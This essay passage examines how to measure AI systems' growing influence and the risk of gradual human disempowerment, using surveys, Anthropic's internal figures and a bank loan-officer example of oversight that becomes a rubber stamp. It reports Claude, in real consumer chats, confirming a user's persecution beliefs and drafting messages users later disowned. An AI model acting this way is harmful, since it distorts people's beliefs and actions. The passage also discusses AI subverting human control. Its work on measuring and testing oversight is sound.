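There is less evidence that people saw a change in who rules. Mamo came closest to describing this when he told a *Newsweek* panel that voters felt the world was "spinning faster and less and less in their control", rather than being angry about any one thing AI had done. Others worried about corruption and about a government that served the rich. These people may have recognised a shift of power towards technology companies, which is different from a shift towards AI systems. If the companies were themselves losing effective power to their AI systems, voters who blamed the owners would have missed that shift.

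A few people raised the larger danger in public. One advertisement in Montana featured Paul Christiano warning that AI might cause human extinction. But the pollsters did not ask whether people thought they could still reverse AI's growing influence. Those who voted for bans presumably thought they could at least stop construction, and in most places they were right.

Data centres are also unusually easy to notice. They are huge, they use a lot of electricity and water, and somebody has to apply for permission to build them. People in focus groups called them "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works". When told that data centres also powered services such as satellite navigation and Netflix, some replied that those already worked fine and asked why more data centres were needed. Residents can vote to keep a data centre out of their town while its council, bank and largest employer,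 without any ballot measure, hand more of their decisions to AI systems running in another state.

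## What can be measured of AI's influence today

A resident of such a town who wants to know how far its bank has come to depend on AI could measure four things. The bank uses AI if its staff consult it. It relies on AI if the work would become clearly slower or worse without it. It has delegated a decision, such as who gets a loan, if the system's answer normally stands. It has lost the ability to take that decision back if it could not afford to have people make it again.

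What matters most for dominance is whether the bank could still take its decisions back, but nearly all the published figures are about use.

### Use and reliance at work

*How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports a Gallup poll from the third quarter of 2026, in which 53% of American employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year and 16% said they used it every day. *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) gives a figure of 28% for use at least once a week, from another study in which Gallup took part. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 38,375 adults that summer, which found that 45% of workers used AI for their work at least once a month. The figures fit together well for separate surveys, but the reported share of workers who use AI can fall almost anywhere between 16% and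 53%, depending on how often someone has to use it to count as a user.

The longest series on businesses' AI use comes from the US Census Bureau. Every two weeks, the bureau sends a questionnaire to 200,000 businesses from a panel of 1.2 million (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). In early October 2026, 24.6% of businesses had used AI in the previous two weeks, up from 17.3% in November 2025, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Willison's chart shows 40.7% AI use among firms with at least 250 employees.

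A long record corrects for a shifting baseline only if the survey question stays the same. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) traces the Bureau's series on business use of AI from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025. In November 2025 the Bureau broadened its question from AI used to produce goods and services to AI used in any business function, and the figure jumped to about 18%. Someone who missed the change in wording would think that AI use had almost doubled within weeks.

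Far fewer firms seem to rely on AI than use it. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69% of their firms used AI, but nine in ten executives said it had affected neither employment nor productivity over the previous three years. The executives themselves used AI for an average of an hour and a half a week. In last winter's Census survey, 95.7% of American businesses reported that AI had not changed how many people they employed. These answers suggest that most firms could at that point have given up AI without much trouble.

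Averages may hide heavy use by the people who make decisions, though. Lazer and colleagues found that 9% of workers save eight or more hours a week with AI and account for more than half of all hours saved. Time savings rise steeply with income and seniority. If the heaviest users are disproportionately decision-makers, an organisation's leaders could come to rely on AI while most of its staff hardly use it.

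### Inside an AI company

The highest figures come from Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude. Anthropic said in an October 2026 securities filing, reported by Infobae, that Claude had written more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Earlier in the year the figure was about 80%, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

The share of code written by AI is a poor measure of how much faster the work goes. According to a guess in an October 2025 post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, engineers would become less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code of very little value.

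Anthropic has also tried to measure something closer to control. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The ratings came from Anthropic's own models. If they overrate Claude's part, the 26% is too high, although a steady bias would distort the trend less. People still supervised the work Claude led, much as a professor supervises a junior scientist's experiment and can cancel it.

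Applying the formula for the Harts' growing wealth to this trend shows how unusual it is. In February, the ratio of work led by Claude to all other work was at most 1 to 99. By August it was 26 to 74, at least 34 times as high, so it doubled on average about every five weeks or faster. At that pace, Claude would be leading half the work about eight weeks after the August estimate. Two data points can't show whether the pace was steady, but if they are roughly right, anyone who checked only once a year could have missed most of the change.

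METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the only good examination by outsiders so far. A small team spent eleven weeks examining internal data on models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about fifteen employees. The estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace comes from this assessment. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out how uncertain the estimate is. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times if one includes other companies' models. METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the speed-up.

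Readers cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic says the details could help other developers go faster, which is plausible. But the redactions leave the public in the position Christiano worried about, where the record comes largely from the party they are trying to judge. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the evidence on automated AI research as almost wholly dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". Anthropic says it plans to give independent evaluators from several organisations access to its internal systems and data, which would help.

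Even perfect figures for Claude's share of the work would not show that it dominates anybody. Horses and oxen once pulled nearly every plough in England, but farmers controlled them and could sell them at will. To show dominance, one would need a record of who prevailed when Claude and people at Anthropic pursued different goals, and a rough estimate of how much slower the company's research would be without Claude.

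### Who decides what

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports an attempt to count decisions directly. It covers about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, in which about 235,000 people worked with Claude Code, a version of Claude that writes and runs software. An AI classifier read each session, listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each one to the person or to Claude. It sorted the decisions into planning (what to do and what counts as finished) and execution (matters such as which files to change).

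On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. Claude performed about ten actions per instruction. When Claude also made most of the planning decisions, it performed about sixteen actions before the person stepped in again.

People are not certain to keep the planning, even if it is reassuring that they now seem to choose the ends and leave the means to the machine. The Harts' steward began on similar terms. According to The Next Web, an internal Anthropic experiment tested how well Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research. Claude matched the human researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

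The study leaves out sessions that run without a person taking part, which Anthropic calls a substantial share of activity. People presumably decide least in those sessions, so across all uses of the tool they probably do less than the reported 70% of the planning.

Research beyond software suggests that people delegate more to AI than many expected. Benzinga's *Anthropic's Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026) reports that three independent groups examined roughly 250,000 conversations with Claude and found that people delegated consequential tasks in more than half of them. The figure doesn't show how often people rejected the results.

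### Text that people do not know a machine wrote

AI might also gain influence through what people read. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang et al., 2025) estimated that by late 2024, AI had helped write about 18% of the text in complaints to an American financial regulator, 24% in corporate press releases and 14% in United Nations press releases. The researchers compared word frequencies in each collection as a whole with those in known human and AI writing, and calculated which mixture of the two fitted best. This method is more reliable for a total than for any single text, but it can miss AI text that somebody has edited heavily.

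The marketing firm Graphite (2025), in *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans*, ran 65,000 English-language web articles through a detection program. The AI-generated share reached about half in late 2024 and then stayed there. Few people may read these articles, since another Graphite study found that humans had written 86% of the articles in Google's search results. Both studies are more than a year old, and AI's share may well be higher now.

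Jenna Russell and colleagues (2025) estimated in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* that AI had written at least part of about 9% of new articles in American newspapers. When they checked 100 of these articles by hand, only five disclosed the use of AI.

Readers differ greatly in how well they can recognize AI writing on their own. In experiments by Maurice Jakesch and two colleagues, published in 2023, 4,600 people judged whether a human or an AI had written short personal profiles, and did hardly better than chance. But in a 2025 study by Russell and two others, five people who often used chatbots for writing judged 300 articles, and their majority verdict was wrong only once. Experience evidently helps, at least with the models of that time, so the skill may spread as more people use AI.

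People also overlook AI in things they use every day. In late 2024, Gallup asked nearly 4,000 Americans about six kinds of product that contain AI, including navigation apps, streaming services and weather forecasts. In the previous week, 99% had used at least one, but 64% did not realise they had used AI. They missed single events, the lowest of the four levels of noticing. This matters little for who rules, because people give up little power when they use products like weather forecasts.

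A more worrying result comes from *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), by Jakesch and colleagues. They asked 1,506 people to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant that the researchers had secretly set to favour one side. These participants were more likely to argue for that side and to agree with it in a survey afterwards. Most did not notice the bias. The experiment covered one topic and a few minutes of writing, and the researchers did not show that the new opinions lasted.

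### Signs of disempowerment in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* is the largest attempt so far to look for such influence outside the laboratory. Two of its four authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. The team used an automated tool to rate 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude and did not read them individually.

The paper defines people as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. The researchers usually couldn't see what people did after a chat, so they mostly rated the potential for harm. A conversation scored highly if, for example, Claude confirmed a user's belief in a plot to persecute them, called a partner "toxic", or wrote complete romantic messages for a user, including the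 emojis, and said when to send them.

Severe cases were rare. BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags 'Disempowerment' Risks in Real-World AI Chats* gives the rates as 1 in 1,300 conversations for distorted beliefs, the most common kind, and 1 in 6,000 for distorted actions. But at the first rate, a service that handled 100 million conversations a day would have about 77,000 severe cases of distorted belief. The problems were concentrated in conversations about personal subjects such as relationships and health.

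Conversations with moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. This trend comes only from chats that users chose to rate, so a change in who sends ratings could explain it. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than others. Some later regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, saying things like "it wasn't me". People may therefore not notice this kind of influence while it is happening because they like it.

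The study measures whether AI misleads individuals, not whether people can do without it. Under its definition, losing a skill doesn't count as disempowerment unless people need that skill to see the world accurately or act on their values. The paper's example is somebody who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. This definition is reasonable for judging one person's welfare, but in Emerson's account, dependence grows when people lose their alternatives. A town's residents could all be well informed and act on their own values, yet still be unable to run their water supply without AI.

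### A reviewer who approves nearly everything

Many organisations promise that a person must approve an AI system's recommendations before they take effect, but this may guarantee little. Suppose the resident's bank has one loan officer, who works eight hours a day. An AI system reads each application and recommends a decision, which takes effect only when she signs it. The system lets the bank attract far more customers, so she has more applications to review in the same eight hours.

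| | Year 1 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications a day | 24 | 240 |
| Time for each | 20 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Recommendations she overturns | 3 a day (12.5%) | 1 a day (0.4%) |
| Decisions with a human signature | 100% | 100% |
| Officers the bank would need without the system | 1 | 10 |
| Officers it has | 1 | 1 |

An inspector who asked whether a person approves every loan would get the same answer in year 1 and year 3. In year 1, the bank could switch the system off and the officer could carry on alone. In year 3, the bank would need nine more officers to switch it off, and it may not find them if other banks have stopped training loan officers. The officer can still refuse any one recommendation, but she would fall far behind if she refused many.

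A bank employee who rarely overturns an AI system's recommendations may be deferring to it, or the system may have improved until she agreed with it. The bank could find out by mixing fifty deliberately bad recommendations into the ones she reviews. She is still a real check if she catches forty-five of them, but if she catches only five, the system is making the decisions. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by projecting images of fake weapons onto X-rays of real luggage.

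According to Anthropic, each of its engineers contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and The Next Web reports that human review has become a bottleneck. If an engineer spent one hour a day reading new code in 2024 and now spent eight, each line would get less than a fifth of the attention it did then. The bottleneck is at least a sign that people are still checking the code. It would be more worrying if the backlog disappeared without anyone hiring more reviewers or finding a better way to check.

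### Proposed indicators of human influence

Several researchers want to track human influence more systematically. Kulveit and colleagues call for ways to estimate how disempowered people are, and the economic figures they cite could serve as a start. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes measures for AI companies, and Anthropic has suggested three of its own. Each would miss something:

| Indicator | Proposed or cited by | What it would miss |
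|---|---|---|
| Workers' share of national income | Kulveit and colleagues | People could still earn good salaries for signing what machines decide |
| Share of AI research spending that goes to capital, such as computers, instead of staff | *Measuring AI R&D Automation* | It also rises when chips become more expensive |
| How researchers spend their time | *Measuring AI R&D Automation* | An hour of careful supervision looks the same as an hour of inattentive supervision |
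| Incidents in which AI subverts people's control | *Measuring AI R&D Automation* | Incidents nobody detects, and power that people hand over willingly |
| Share of AI research that AI performs | Anthropic | Whether people could stop it or do it themselves |
| How well people oversee AI agents | Anthropic | Whether the company could afford to act on what the overseers find |
| How a company divides its computing power | Anthropic | Whose advice led to the division |

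Workers' share of income is the only one of these measures with a long record. In the United States it has hardly changed for more than a century, so a large fall would stand out. But it could fall late, and in the bank example the officer's salary in year 3 may be higher than ever.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, the October 2026 paper that defined permanent disempowerment, represents human influence with a single number,

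*H*(*t*) ∈ [0, 1],

where 0 means that people have no meaningful agency at time *t* and 1 means that they have strong effective influence. The paper is frank that this is only shorthand. It offers no calibrated scale or threshold, and leaves open how influence is spread among people and which decisions they can still contest.

Because of those gaps, two countries could both score 0.5 but have different problems. In one, all citizens have lost about half their say to AI systems. In the other, a few company owners control the country's AI completely and everyone else has no say. Only the first has clearly seen a shift towards machines. For permanence, the paper uses a separate quantity, the probability that people will keep or regain their influence, which nobody knows how to estimate well.

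Simpler measures might reveal more. The resident could ask the bank to publish how often its staff overrule the system, how many planted errors they catch, and what happened the last time they worked a week without it. The first two are easy to collect. A week without the system would show most directly whether staff can still take over the decisions again, but it would delay loans and annoy customers, and the bank has little reason to accept that while the system is working well.
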